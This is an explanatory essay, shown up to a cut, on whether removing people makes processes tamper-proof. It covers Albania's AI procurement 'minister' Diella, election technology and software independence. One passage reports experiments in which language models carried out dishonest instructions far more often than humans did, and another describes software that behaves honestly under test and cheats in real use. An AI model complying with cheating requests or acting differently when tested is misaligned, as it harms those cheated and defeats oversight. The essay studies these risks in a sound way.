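# Removing people from a process to prevent tampering, when an AI system becomes the single point of failure

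## What is being claimed when people are removed to make a process trustworthy?

Governments often present automation as a defence against corruption. A ministry, software vendor or election office gives a program work that people used to do, such as sorting forms, counting votes or scoring applications, and argues that the result deserves more trust because fewer people can interfere with it. This trust argument concerns tampering, the deliberate changing of a result, rather than honest mistakes, speed or cost. People make it about public procurement (the way a state buys goods and works), elections, exam marking and accounting. Its weakness is that if one program produces every result, anyone who can corrupt or mislead that program can change them all.

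On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system, Diella, as minister for public procurement in his new cabinet. Bribes and favours have long decided many of the country's public tenders (invitations to companies to bid for state contracts). Diella would help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of ...", according to Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a law firm's note on the announcement. Rama argued that the system would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). An opinion piece in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald that month made the same claim, referring to "an incorruptible algorithm".

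The system itself did much less. AKSHI, the National Agency for the Information Society, had launched Diella in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the portal where citizens apply for official documents. According to Koha's *Albania created "Diella" to fight corruption*, a summary of a New York Times article, that was still its practical work a year later, though the government expected it to score bids soon. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described Diella as "eventually" evaluating tenders, with the details not fully set out. Koha also relays a finding by experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations that the AI ministry had already made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of Koha's account, and the finding may have been misreported between the original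 analysis and Koha's summary of a summary.

The appointment was also legally odd. Akin notes that observers took the title as symbolic because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be citizens, over 18 and mentally competent. The presidential decree that appointed the government made Rama himself responsible for Diella.

### The investigation at AKSHI

Three months after the announcement, SPAK, Albania's special prosecution service for corruption and organised crime, moved against AKSHI, the agency that had built the system. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) lists measures against eight people. AKSHI's director general, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy went under house arrest. Three businessmen and a senior Tirana police officer could not leave the country. SPAK also had arrest warrants for two men it regards as the scheme's leaders, but both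 escaped.

Prosecutors allege that a structured criminal group steered AKSHI's tenders to companies it had picked in advance. They say the group used threats and violence to make rival bidders withdraw appeals, some of which could have changed the ranking of the bids, and that the three businessmen helped with fictitious invoices and sham participation. IntelliNews, citing an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, also reports alleged kickbacks to officials, with some of the cash hidden in wine boxes, and an order to seize more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

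These are all allegations. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged Karçanaj, her deputy and two owners of technology companies, but had indicted none of them. The case has since widened and has not concluded. Police caught Ergys Agasi, one of the two alleged leaders, on 26 August 2026, according to Albanian Daily News' *508 Communications between Former Intelligence Chief and Businessman under Investigation* (2026). The High Court lifted the house arrest of Karçanaj, by now the former director, on appeal. She must instead report to the judicial police twice a month and may not travel abroad, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*, from early November.

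The affair also reached Vlora Hyseni, the head of the state intelligence service. OBCT's *Albania's intelligence chief placed under house arrest* gives the grounds for the house arrest as helping the alleged perpetrator of a crime and disclosing classified information. Accusations of passive corruption and money laundering followed in November, when Albanian Daily News' *Former Albanian Intelligence Chief Faces Two Additional Charges in AKSHI Investigation* (2026) described the investigation as still open. Hyseni admits regular contact with Agasi but denies that Agasi got information from the service.

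No source found so far shows anyone using Diella to rig a tender. IntelliNews reports that its development contract was not among the suspect ones. Diella also does not yet score bids. But AKSHI runs the government's digital infrastructure, including Diella. Had the plan gone ahead, procurement officials would have stopped scoring bids, while AKSHI's managers and technicians would still have controlled the servers and software. This is true even if a court clears every suspect, because their access does not depend on whether the agency is honest.

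An honest scoring program might have stopped some of the alleged scheme. If officials ranked bids wrongly, a program that applied the published criteria might have ranked them correctly. But a program that scores only the documents it is given could not detect that a losing bidder entered only for show, or that a rival dropped an appeal because somebody threatened him.

### The argument in premises

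Set out in steps, the trust argument is short.

1. People are the ones who tamper with results.
2. Automation takes people out of the process.
3. So automation takes tampering out of the process.

The first premise is roughly true, but the second is true only of the people at the desks. Others still write the software, choose the examples a model learns from, install updates, run the servers and supply the documents. The conclusion follows only if nobody can tamper with the automation, a premise the argument's supporters rarely state. Albanian sceptics noticed this gap within days. Tirana Times reported at the time that Rama's government had given no details about human oversight or safeguards against manipulation of the system.

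Nepali police allege that two groups took part in hacking the website of the state's Public Procurement Monitoring Office and changing bid prices in public contracts. Their report names 22 defendants, and prosecutors have taken the case to court, according to the news site Setopati. The allegation has not been proved. If it is true, the accused attacked the bidding system itself, and removing officials from the evaluation would not have prevented the attack.

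Few people would defend the hidden premise in its absolute form once it is stated. A careful supporter would claim instead that automation leaves fewer people able to tamper, and that fewer is better. That claim is much more plausible, but whether it holds depends on what each remaining person can do, which is easiest to see with a single document.

### One form, from paper to total

Suppose that every village school writes its number of pupils on a paper form, and the education ministry adds up the numbers to share out money. One school writes 140. In the old process, a clerk at a district office reads the form and types 140 into a ledger, which adds it to the total. In the new process, a member of staff scans the form, and software turns the image into machine-readable characters, which is called optical character recognition (OCR). Offices now often use a vision-language model for this,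 an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The number goes into a database, and a program adds it to the total.

Security engineers call the places where someone could interfere with a system its attack surface. Here is roughly how the attack surface of the school's form compares before and after automation.

| Stage | When clerks type the forms | When a model reads them |
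|---|---|---|
| Filling in | The school can write a false number | The same |
| Carrying and storing | Anyone with the paper can alter, swap or lose it | The same, up to the scan |
| Scanning | No such stage | Whoever runs the scanner can leave forms out or feed in others; someone can alter the stored image |
| Reading | The clerk can type a different number | Someone can corrupt the model or its settings, or prepare a page that misleads it |
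| Recording | Anyone who can edit the ledger can change the entry | Anyone with write access to the database can change the entry |
| Adding up | Whoever keeps the ledger can change the sum | Whoever controls the adding program can change the sum |
| Publishing | Whoever announces the total can announce another | The same |

Several rows do not change. A school that wants more money can still write 190 on its form, and a perfect reading machine will report 190. Scanning is a new row. The main change is in the reading row, where one model replaces many clerks. Fewer people can interfere at that step, which is what supporters of the trust argument have in mind. But those few, and outsiders who learn how to mislead the model, can affect every form it reads.

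Election specialists distinguish retail fraud, which tampers with a few items at a time, from wholesale fraud, which changes very many through one act. A clerk who enters false numbers to help a cousin's school commits retail fraud, while someone who alters the model so that it misreads forms from a whole region commits wholesale fraud. The model has become a single point of failure, a component whose failure or corruption makes the whole result wrong.

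Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 200 clerks each type an equal share of the forms, and that each independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If five technicians maintain the model instead, each with the same independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one is corrupt falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Automation is much safer on this measure, and the slogan "fewer people can touch it" relies on this measure.

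The comparison reverses if we count the forms at risk instead. Each corrupt clerk can spoil one two-hundredth of the forms, so on average 1% of all forms are at risk. The chance that corrupt clerks handle more than a twentieth of the forms, which would take at least eleven of them, is well below one in ten thousand. With the model, there is a 4.9% chance that *all* the forms are at risk, so the average is 4.9%. To bring the averages level, each technician would have to be about a fifth as likely to be corrupt as each clerk, and even then a corrupt technician would put every form at risk.

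The sum is crude, and it can make the old process look safer than it was because it treats clerks as independent. They aren't independent if they share a boss who can pressure all of them, and the AKSHI allegations are about an organised group that included officials. A manual process can also have a single point of failure, such as one official who keeps the final ledger. Five technicians may be easier to vet than a large, changing staff of clerks. So the comparative version of the argument can be right, but it needs evidence about the particular process, which a head count does not provide.

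### Three jobs that people do

The argument also makes no distinction between the jobs people do. In the school-form process they do at least three, and removing people from each has a different effect.

The first job is handling items, which means carrying the forms, scanning them and typing the numbers. The trust argument is strongest here because a handler can change a result directly. If a machine reads the form, no typist can be bribed to alter the numbers.

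People may also approve cases, as when a supervisor has to sign off each school's figure before the ministry pays. Engineers say a process has a "human in the loop" when a person must act on or approve a case before the result takes effect. Approvers can let a false figure through, or hold up an honest one until somebody pays them, but they can also stop an error or a fraud before the money leaves. Removing them takes away both an opportunity for bribery and a chance to catch mistakes and fraud. Which loss matters more depends on the process and on whether the approvers actually look at what they sign.

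An auditor who compares fifty archived forms with the database after the fact cannot change what any school receives by doing so. A corrupt auditor can do harm by staying silent about a fraud or inventing one, but another auditor can repeat the check as long as the paper forms still exist. Removing auditors therefore hardly reduces the opportunities to tamper, and mostly reduces the chance that anyone detects tampering.

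People who argue that removing staff makes a process trustworthy usually count only those who handle the data. Handling and checking are less separate in an office than on paper, so a ministry that means to remove only the handling can also lose the checking. A clerk who types forms from the same forty schools every year will question a figure of 1,400 from a village that always reports about 140, even though nobody gave the clerk the job of checking. When a model takes over the typing, that check disappears unless somebody builds a replacement, and an official who counts only handlers will not notice the loss.

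Checkers also need records that show how a result came about (an audit trail). Designers of voting systems go further and ask for software independence, which means that an undetected change or error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome. Albania's government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable. That promise is a better reason for trust than the absence of officials, provided that someone outside AKSHI can use the records and is free to act on them.

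In public procurement, losing bidders do much of that outside checking. They know the market, have read the tender documents, and have a reason to complain. If the prosecutors are right about AKSHI, the group understood this, since it threatened the companies that had appealed.

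## When has less human handling reduced tampering?

The best evidence for the trust argument comes from places where tampering was crude, common and local. In India before the late 1990s, gangs working for a candidate sometimes seized a polling station and stuffed its ballot box, a practice known as booth capture. The Election Commission began replacing paper ballots with electronic voting machines in 1998, partly to stop this. Voters press a button beside a candidate's symbol, and a separate control unit stores the vote.

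The machine accepts at most five votes a minute, so casting a vote for all 1,500 registered voters at the largest polling stations would take at least five hours. That leaves the police plenty of time to arrive. The official in charge can also press a button that ends voting.

### Two studies of the Indian machines

Indian states vote on different schedules, and some constituencies got electronic voting machines years before others. Debnath, Kapoor and Ravi (2017), in *The Impact of Electronic Voting Machines on Electoral Frauds, Democracy, and Development*, used these differences in timing to estimate how a constituency's results changed when it got the machines, controlling for nationwide changes in each year and for local trends. Their data cover 164 state elections between 1976 and 2007.

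Turnout fell by 3.18 percentage points, from an average of about 63% with paper ballots. The economists interpreted this as fake votes disappearing. Rejected ballots, which had averaged almost 2,000 per constituency, nearly disappeared, and the incumbent party's vote share fell by 3.62 points, from about 35%.

The economists observed no fraud themselves, but inferred that the machines had reduced it from where turnout fell most. The number of voters dropped more sharply in the three states where the Commission had most often ordered polling stations to vote again, and in close contests the fall in turnout was about three times as large in the four states where many legislators faced criminal charges. Honest voters might also have stayed away because of queues or dislike of the machines, so the economists checked surveys of some 36,000 voters and found no overall effect of the machines on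 whether people managed to vote. But 20 of the 24 surveyed elections used only machines and just one used only paper, so the surveys allow little comparison between the two.

Other parts of the paper are reasons for caution. The introduction gives the fall in the incumbent party's chance of re-election in the high-fraud states as 23 points, but the results section gives it as 11. Debnath and colleagues also credit the machines with 30% fewer murders in four states relative to the rest of the country. An effect that large from a change in how people vote suggests that something else was also improving in those states.

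*Technology and Protest* (Desai and Lee, 2019), the rival study, covers national elections and compares the 45 constituencies that used machines in 1999 with the other 498, which kept paper until 2004. Invalid votes fell from 1.93% to 0.04%, and votes for minor candidates rose by about as much. Desai and Lee take this to mean that many spoiled ballots had been protests. They found little sign that fraud changed. The parties governing the states lost no votes, and turnout did not fall in the areas most exposed to fraud. Turnout fell slightly overall, but the drop disappeared when they compared the constituencies with machines to similar or neighbouring ones. They conclude that either fraud was rarer than people supposed or the machines did not affect it.

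The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 1999 pilot seats were richer and more urban than the country as a whole, and included all of Delhi and all but one seat in Mumbai. Gangs preferred isolated stations with few police, so the seats Desai and Lee studied probably had little booth capture to remove. The state study includes the states most prone to fraud, but most constituencies there switched together, so its estimate depends on comparing earlier elections with later ones. Over the same years the Commission was also introducing photo identity cards and spreading polling over several days so that more police could attend. Controlling for the number of polling days did not shrink the estimate, but that does not account for the other changes. Allie, who took no part in either study, describes the Indian evidence on turnout as mixed.

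### Bulgaria's 300-voter line

Three Bulgarian general elections in 2021 and 2022 allow a cleaner test, because voting by machine was compulsory in polling stations with 300 or more registered voters, while smaller stations kept paper ballots. Stations with 299 and 301 voters should differ little except in how people voted, so Djourelova and Tsankova (2025), in *The Electoral Effects of Voting Technology*, looked for a jump in the results at the 300-voter threshold.

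Turnout was 4.9 percentage points lower just above the cutoff. The party that had led at each polling station in the earlier paper elections lost between a fifth and a quarter of its votes there, while votes for other parties showed no clear change. This pattern would be expected if the lost votes had been bought or invented, since the locally dominant party is the one with brokers, and with friends among the polling staff. The machines blocked a known scheme in which brokers gave voters pre-filled ballots, and they probably made it harder for staff to alter ballots during the count.

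A survey of about 1,800 people also supports this. Villagers who voted at machine stations were 26 percentage points less likely than other villagers to have heard of vote-buying nearby, though this comparison includes only about 200 people. The technology deterred roughly equal shares of voters at both kinds of station. Turnout also fell by a similar amount across whole municipalities, so the vote-buyers had probably not just moved to the smaller stations.

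When parliament later let voters at the larger stations choose between machine and paper, the effect on turnout disappeared. That supports the trust argument, because turnout rose only when nobody could vote on paper. But people could still check the Bulgarian machines, which print each vote on a slip that the voter puts into a ballot box. Since 2023, officials have counted those slips by hand to get the official machine result.

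### Tenders, wages and taxes

Road building gives officials subtler opportunities to tamper. In India's rural roads programme, engineers decide which bidders are technically qualified, and the lowest price among those bidders wins. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues, 2016) examined 188 contracts that the state of Uttar Pradesh had tendered on paper. In 95% of them, only one firm's price was considered. In the 24 cases where engineers disqualified anyone, they left only one bidder.

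Nine states moved these tenders online between 2004 and 2009. Contractors uploaded their bids, and the system hid their names and prices from officials until the technical review was over. The economists compared states before and after the change with states that still used paper. They did the same for public works in Indonesia, where provinces switched one after another. The data cover more than 20,000 Indian contracts and 14,000 Indonesian tenders.

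| Outcome | India | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Price | No detectable fall; a saving above about 3% is unlikely | No detectable fall, but the estimates are looser |
| Lateness | No change | Late construction contracts down 16 points, from about 95%, with a wide margin of error |
| Quality | Finished roads that passed first inspection up 12 points, from 83% | Not measured |
| Winners | Local firms' share down 11 points | Local consulting firms' share down 23 points, with a wide margin of error |

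At least half of the improvement in Indian roads came from better contractors winning the work, rather than from the old contractors doing better. The quality grades are fairly trustworthy because the inspectors were retired engineers from other states, assigned to roads at random. But roads still under construction showed no improvement.

Lewis-Faupel and colleagues did not measure bribes. Roads could have improved at the same price because officials could no longer steer work to friends who skimped on materials, or because tender notices reached good firms further away, with no change in anyone's honesty. The Indonesian results don't fit well with the idea that removing people caused the improvement, because bidders there still had to submit their final bids on paper.

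*E-Governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020) tested a reform to a public-works wage scheme in the Indian state of Bihar. Village councils had been requesting advances through layers of officials, and the reform replaced those requests with electronic invoices that triggered payment. Spending fell by 24% with no fall in the work people did, which suggests that officials had been claiming wages for work nobody had done. Payments to workers also became slower.

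Okunogbe and Pouliquen (2022), in *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption*, studied firms in Tajikistan that began filing their taxes online instead of in person. Average payments did not change, but firms that had probably been evading tax paid about twice as much, and firms that had probably been honest paid less. This pattern is consistent with tax officials having taken bribes to lower the first group's taxes and overcharged the second.

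### Counting accurately is a separate claim

People who want fewer hands on ballots often add that machines count better. That claim is about honest mistakes, and it has good support. *Learning from Recounts*, by Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues, compared original tallies with statewide recounts in Wisconsin. It added up the differences regardless of direction, so that a vote wrongly added in one place would not cancel out a vote lost in another. The error rate was 0.21% in a 2011 judicial election and 0.59% in the 2016 presidential election, or 0.17% in 2016 without write-in votes. The original tallies were more accurate when scanners counted the ballots than when people did.

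Karnopp's *Is hand counting ballots less accurate and slower than scanning them?* reports a similar gap in older New Hampshire elections, with discrepancies of 0.5% for scanned ballots and 0.9% for hand-counted ones. In March 2024 the Republican Party in Gillespie County, Texas, counted its primary ballots by hand, then found errors in the tallies of 12 of its 13 precincts.

Scanners also fail, and their errors tend to affect many ballots in the same way, whereas a tired volunteer's miscounts are scattered. After the 2016 election, the advocacy group Wisconsin Election Integrity organised a citizens' count of six wards. It found that officials in one Racine ward had missed 6.1% of the valid presidential votes, even in the recount. State officials suspected that voters had used ink the scanners could not detect, which would cause the scanners to miss every ballot marked with it.

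None of this measures tampering. A corrupt counter may miscount only the ballots needed to change the result, while an honest but sloppy one may make many mistakes without changing the winner. If anything, sloppy counting helps a cheat, because a few altered tallies are harder to notice among many innocent mistakes. Accurate machines make small frauds easier to spot, but only if somebody compares the machine's count with the ballots.

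### What the successes removed

The successful reforms all took one power away from people in many places who could each change a little. These people were gang members with a ballot box, brokers with filled-in ballots, engineers who could see whose bid they were rejecting, and village and district officials who drew wages for nonexistent workers. This kind of fraud matters only when it is repeated many times, so a reform that makes each act slower or easier to notice can greatly reduce the total, even if it stops no single act completely.

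The reformers also designed the limit of five votes a minute and the rule that hides bidders' names to block specific tricks they already knew about. Anyone can state such a rule and test whether the system follows it. The Indian voting machine is simple too, with a small set of instructions fixed in its circuits. A model that reads forms or scores bids has learned its behaviour from examples, so nobody can check it by reading a short list of rules. The record of the simple devices therefore applies only partly to such models.

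Most of the people also stayed in the process. Officials still ran the polling stations, engineers still judged the bidders, and inspectors still walked the roads. They lost a particular chance to interfere, and outsiders could still see much of the result. Diella was supposed to go much further by taking over the evaluation of bids.

### When people tell a machine to cheat

The person who gives the machine its instructions also stays in the process. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested what that person does. They ran 13 experiments with several thousand participants. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and were paid more for reporting a higher number, so they could gain by lying.

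Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. When they had to write explicit rules, such as which number to report for each roll, about three-quarters stayed honest. Honesty fell further when they chose example data for the machine to learn from. When they could only set a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five stayed honest. Setting the goal towards profit lets a person benefit from a lie without having to state it.

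In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language to either another person or a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots). They did not consistently request more cheating from the models than from people. However, human agents often refused requests for outright cheating, even though obeying would have paid them. The models carried out such requests far more often. Explicitly prohibiting cheating reduced this but usually did not end it.

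The experiments used small sums in an online game, and the participants were not officials who risked prison or their pensions. The language models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may refuse more often. The size of the effect in a ministry is therefore unknown. But the experiments show a drawback of removing people that is easy to miss when counting only how many people handle a process. A corrupt manager with 200 clerks needs many of them to agree, and any of them may refuse, gossip or keep a copy. If the manager has one program instead, there may be nobody left who has to agree. The manager can also make the instruction sound respectable, for example by telling a scoring system to favour "reliable suppliers" without telling anyone that this means a friend's company.

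### The fraud that averages miss

The field studies estimate average effects over thousands of polling stations or contracts. That works for retail fraud but is poorly suited to finding a rare wholesale fraud by whoever controls the system. If such a fraud affected one election in 200, there would be a 44% chance that it affected none of the 164 state elections in the Indian study, even if all of them had used machines.

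Researchers might also miss fraud that is in their data. In India, the economists analysed vote totals produced by the machines themselves. A steady tilt towards the parties in power would probably have shown up, and neither Indian study found one. However, security researchers have argued that a skilled group with access to the machines could alter them, and a single well-hidden change in a few constituencies would look like an ordinary swing in the vote. Djourelova and Tsankova note that their result comes from a country with independent electoral institutions, and they leave open what an authoritarian government might do with the same machines.

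The best defence against this kind of fraud is a record that does not depend on the machine. A check of printed slips against machine totals after India's 2019 election found no mismatch, according to Brookings' *How electronic voting machines have improved India's democracy*. One of the economists behind the state-election study worked at Brookings, but the check is the right kind of evidence. It does not cover the elections in that study, because Indian machines printed no slips in national elections until 2014, and then only in some constituencies.

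## What did electronic voting show about replacing many handlers with one program?

Indian engineers built a simple, single-purpose voting machine, but American counties mostly bought computers. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, when Florida officials argued over half-punched ballot cards, Congress paid states to replace their old equipment. Many chose direct-recording electronic machines (DREs), which had touchscreens and recorded votes only in electronic memory. Officials using them had no cards to misread and no paper ballots to lose or forge.

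Vendors sold the machines as secure and kept their software secret. *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004) noted that some vendors presented the secrecy itself as a protection. Many governments seem to have bought the machines without questioning such claims.

### What the examiners found

The first voting software to be examined thoroughly in public was exposed by accident. Employees of Diebold, then the second-largest American vendor, had left a copy on a company server that anyone could reach, and campaigner Bev Harris found it. Kohno and three other computer scientists read the part that ran the voting terminal. They concluded that a voter with no inside help could vote any number of times without the terminal detecting it, and that poll workers could change votes. They also saw no sign of a process limiting what a single developer could add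 to the program.

The researchers had no voting machine to test, and Diebold called their findings unrealistic. Maryland then hired two firms to examine the system, and Ohio hired a third. The three reports supported the findings and showed that many of the problems remained in newer versions. One firm carried out some of the attacks in a mock election.

In 2006 a team at Princeton obtained a real voting machine. In *Practical Attacks on Real-world E-voting*, Halderman describes how he and two colleagues wrote a demonstration program that moved votes between candidates and changed every other record on the machine to match, so that even a careful examination of its files would find nothing wrong. The program could also spread between machines during ordinary election work. Counties with more than a tenth of America's registered voters used this family of machines in that November's election.

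California's chief election official, Debra Bowen, ordered a wider review in 2007. She gave 42 researchers (Blaze, *California voting systems code review now released*) access to the equipment and source code of Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Bishop and Wagner, who led the work, reported in *Risks of E-voting* (2007) that all three systems had serious and surprisingly similar flaws. Malicious software on one machine could reach the county's central computer when officials collected the results, then spread to every machine in the county at the next election. Federal testing had repeatedly missed the flaws.

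That August, Bowen set stricter conditions for using the machines, according to the California Secretary of State's office. Each polling place could keep only one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen, for voters with disabilities, although counties could also use the machines for early voting. The digital-rights group EFF reported that if a machine crashed, officials had to check all its votes by hand. Later that year, Ohio commissioned its own review, which found flaws in the Diebold system that the earlier reviews had missed. So even a review by skilled people with full access could not show that a system had no more flaws. By 2014, 70% of American voters were using paper ballots.

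### Georgia's touchscreens

Georgia kept its paperless Diebold machines until the end of 2019, when a federal judge's order in a lawsuit brought by voters forced it to stop using them. The state replaced them with ballot-marking devices from Dominion Voting Systems. The voter makes choices on a touchscreen, a printer produces a paper ballot, and a separate scanner counts it. The ballot lists the choices in small text, but the scanner reads only a QR code, which voters cannot read for themselves.

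The lawsuit continued, and in September 2020 the court let the plaintiffs' experts examine a device. Halderman (2023) reports that in about twelve person-weeks he and Drew Springall of Auburn University found flaws in nearly every part of the system that an attacker could reach. The worst flaw would let someone who controlled a county's central election computer put malicious software on every touchscreen in the county.

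The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed nine flaws in Dominion's ImageCast X voting device but had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election (*Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X*, 2022). An attacker would need physical access to a device, access to the central system, or a way to change files before officials loaded them. Dominion updated its software, but Georgia's Secretary of State, Brad Raffensperger, put off installing the update until after the 2024 presidential election.

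Dominion had hired the research organisation MITRE to assess the findings. MITRE judged that five of the six attacks it considered could affect only one device at a time. It called the sixth infeasible because of controls on access to the equipment and software, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Update to MITRE Report* (2023), in which Raffensperger called the risks "theoretical and imaginary". MITRE had assumed that the access controls were strict and effective. Halderman replied that in early 2021 local election insiders had repeatedly given outsiders access to one county's equipment, and that copies of the state's voting software had circulated since. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether county staff guard the equipment properly.

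The argument continues. In June 2026 Georgia's lawmakers postponed changes to the QR-code system until 2028, leaving it in place for the 2026 midterms (ABC News, *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*, 2026). In October the executive director of the State Election Board asked the Trump administration to examine the machines and ban counting votes by QR code (Groves, *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines*, 2026).

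### "Certification, testing and seals are enough"

In 2007, vendors and many election officials replied, much as Georgia did in 2023, that researchers in a laboratory have time and access that no real attacker would get. Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) compared California's test to breaking into a bank vault after somebody had removed the front door, the guard, the tellers and the alarm. It said that real counties put tamper-evident seals on the machines, film their warehouses and test the equipment before each election. Hart InterCivic (2007) likewise said that security depends on people and procedures as well as technology.

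They had a point, since the California testers deliberately assumed no such safeguards, according to Bishop's *Overview of Red Team Reports* (2007). Their results show what the software would allow, not how likely anyone is to succeed. CISA also thought counties could prevent or detect attacks on the Georgia device if they diligently took its recommended precautions.

But this reply undermines the trust argument, which was that the machines would reduce how much depended on the people who handle votes. If a machine is secure only while warehouse staff, technicians and poll workers protect it, the public still has to trust all of them. Locks and seals do little when the people who hold the keys let outsiders in, as they did in Georgia.

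Certification does not guarantee that a voting machine's software is correct. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, point out that checking a machine for certified software shows only that it runs the version a laboratory tested, which may still contain errors. Even this check can fail. CISA found that the Georgia device relied on its own software to report what it was running. According to Halderman, the federal certifier, the EAC, held that none of the flaws he reported broke the certification rules then in force. The EAC (2022) has said that testing under its newer guidelines will include attempts to break into the machines.

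Officials also test machines by casting votes whose correct total they know. A dishonest program might count these votes correctly and cheat only in the real election. Sequoia accepted that a program could tell the machine's test mode from a real election, and relied on parallel testing, in which officials set aside some machines on election day and vote on them as if they were in use. Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, later objected that parallel testing works against malicious software only if nobody can signal to the software that a test is under way.

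Parallel testing also cannot show whether a fault affected the result, or recover lost votes. Rivest and Wack cite a voting system that should have been able to store 10,000 votes but could store only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election. They doubt that parallel testing would have caught the fault.

Certificates also become less reliable over time, because machines can stay in service for twenty or thirty years. In 2009, researchers used a method first published in 2007 to defeat a protection that had seemed strong when engineers designed it in the 1980s.

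Sequoia's best answer was that voters could check a printed record of their votes and officials could audit those records afterwards. This is a good defence, but it works by catching the software's mistakes, so nobody has to believe that the software is secure.

### How many people have to know?

A voting program makes wholesale fraud possible because each machine in a county gets its software or election files from the same source. The staff who distribute these files also distribute any hidden change. The program also writes the machine's own records and can make them agree with a false total. Kohno and colleagues wrote that the insiders who could exploit this included election officials, the developers of the voting software and the developers of the operating system it runs on.

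Many people still deliver the machines, plug them in and carry memory cards back to the county office, but someone can now commit fraud without any of them knowing.

A task force of security specialists compared attacks on voting systems in *The Machinery of Democracy*, a 2006 report from the Brennan Center for Justice. The center is a policy institute at New York University's law school. The task force counted the "informed participants" each attack needed, meaning people whose help the attack requires and who know enough about it to stop or expose it. An attack that needs more of them is harder because any one of them might talk.

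The task force examined more than 120 threats to the three main kinds of voting system: paperless touchscreens, touchscreens that also print a record, and scanned paper ballots. It concluded that all three had serious weaknesses and that attacks on software required the fewest people to take part knowingly. States could fix the worst problems, mainly by comparing a random selection of paper records with the electronic totals, but few were doing so. The task force doubted that paper records had much value if nobody audited them.

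To illustrate the measure with invented numbers, suppose a plotter wants to move 10,000 votes in a hand count, and each corrupt counting team can move 50. The plot needs 200 teams. If it needs only one participant in each team, and each participant independently has a 2% chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A single insider who changes the counting program would have a 2% chance of exposure.

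This is compatible with the school-form example, where automation made it less likely that anyone was corrupt. Automation can do that and also make a large fraud much easier to keep secret.

The 98% figure depends heavily on each participant's exposure being independent of the others'. Suppose instead that nobody investigates nine elections out of ten, and that in the tenth an honest prosecutor gives every participant a 20% chance of exposure. The average risk for each participant is still 2%, but the chance that anyone is exposed falls to about 10%. A place where one party controls the police and the newspapers may look like this, so needing many participants protects a hand count least where fraud is easiest to organise. Dependence can also work against the plotter, because one participant who confesses may name the others. People who refused to join may talk too.

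Catching some of the teams also helps little unless it leads to a wider correction. If the 200 teams act independently, investigators would catch four on average. Those four would have moved 200 votes, so correcting only their votes would leave 9,800 stolen. The insider's 2% risk of being caught is also a guess, and it may be too low, because few people can change the program and investigators would have a short list of suspects. But even a 20% risk would be far below the 98% chance of catching at least one of the 200 teams.

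### Software independence

Rivest and Wack proposed a test that does not depend on how many people are in the plot. They call a voting system software independent when "an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or ...". A system can meet this definition even if its software has errors nobody has noticed, provided that any wrong result they cause could be discovered.

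*On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) explains software dependence with a thought experiment. A voting system depends on its software if someone who secretly replaced all of it with their own could then change who wins without fear of detection. Inspecting the software does not count as a way to detect the change, because finding every fault in a complex program is practically impossible.

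A system is *strongly* software independent if officials can also correct a wrong result without rerunning the election. This can depend on the law as well as the machine. A touchscreen that prints each vote is strongly software independent if the printout can legally serve as the ballot in a recount. If officials can use the printout only to show that something went wrong, the system is only weakly software independent.

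| System | Software independent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paperless touchscreen, even with parallel testing | No | The software writes the only record of the votes |
| Touchscreen that prints a record for the voter to check | Yes, and strongly if the paper can serve as the ballot | People can compare the paper with the electronic total |
| Hand-marked ballots read by a scanner | Yes, strongly | People can recount the ballots |
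| Ballot-marking device and scanner | Yes, if enough voters check the printout | Only voters can notice that it printed the wrong choice |
| Most cryptographic voting systems | Yes, strongly | Voters can check that their votes reached the count, and outsiders can check the total |
| Electronic list of voters with no paper copy | No | Nobody can check how many people voted |

By this test, India's machines failed until they began printing slips, while the Bulgarian machines pass.

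If malicious software on Georgia's devices changed only the QR code, people could catch it by counting the printed text. If it changed the text too, every later audit would confirm the false result. Only voters could notice, and in a mock election run by Halderman's team, just 6% of participants reported a changed vote. Officials would not know which complaints to believe and could not recover the right result without a new election. Rivest's verdict on such devices assumes that voters would notice changes like these.

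### Independent of the software, but dependent on whom?

Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, turned the definition into mathematics and found that it leaves a lot unsaid. They write *P* for the whole voting system and *S* for the software in it that we refuse to trust. *P[S′]* is the same system with altered software. An audit *a* examines the evidence from an election and either passes or fails the result. In one of their versions, the system is software independent if some available audit *a* meets this condition for all possible votes, all altered software *S′* and every way the election could then run:

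> either the result is one that the correct software could have produced, or the probability that *a* fails it is greater than *p₀*.

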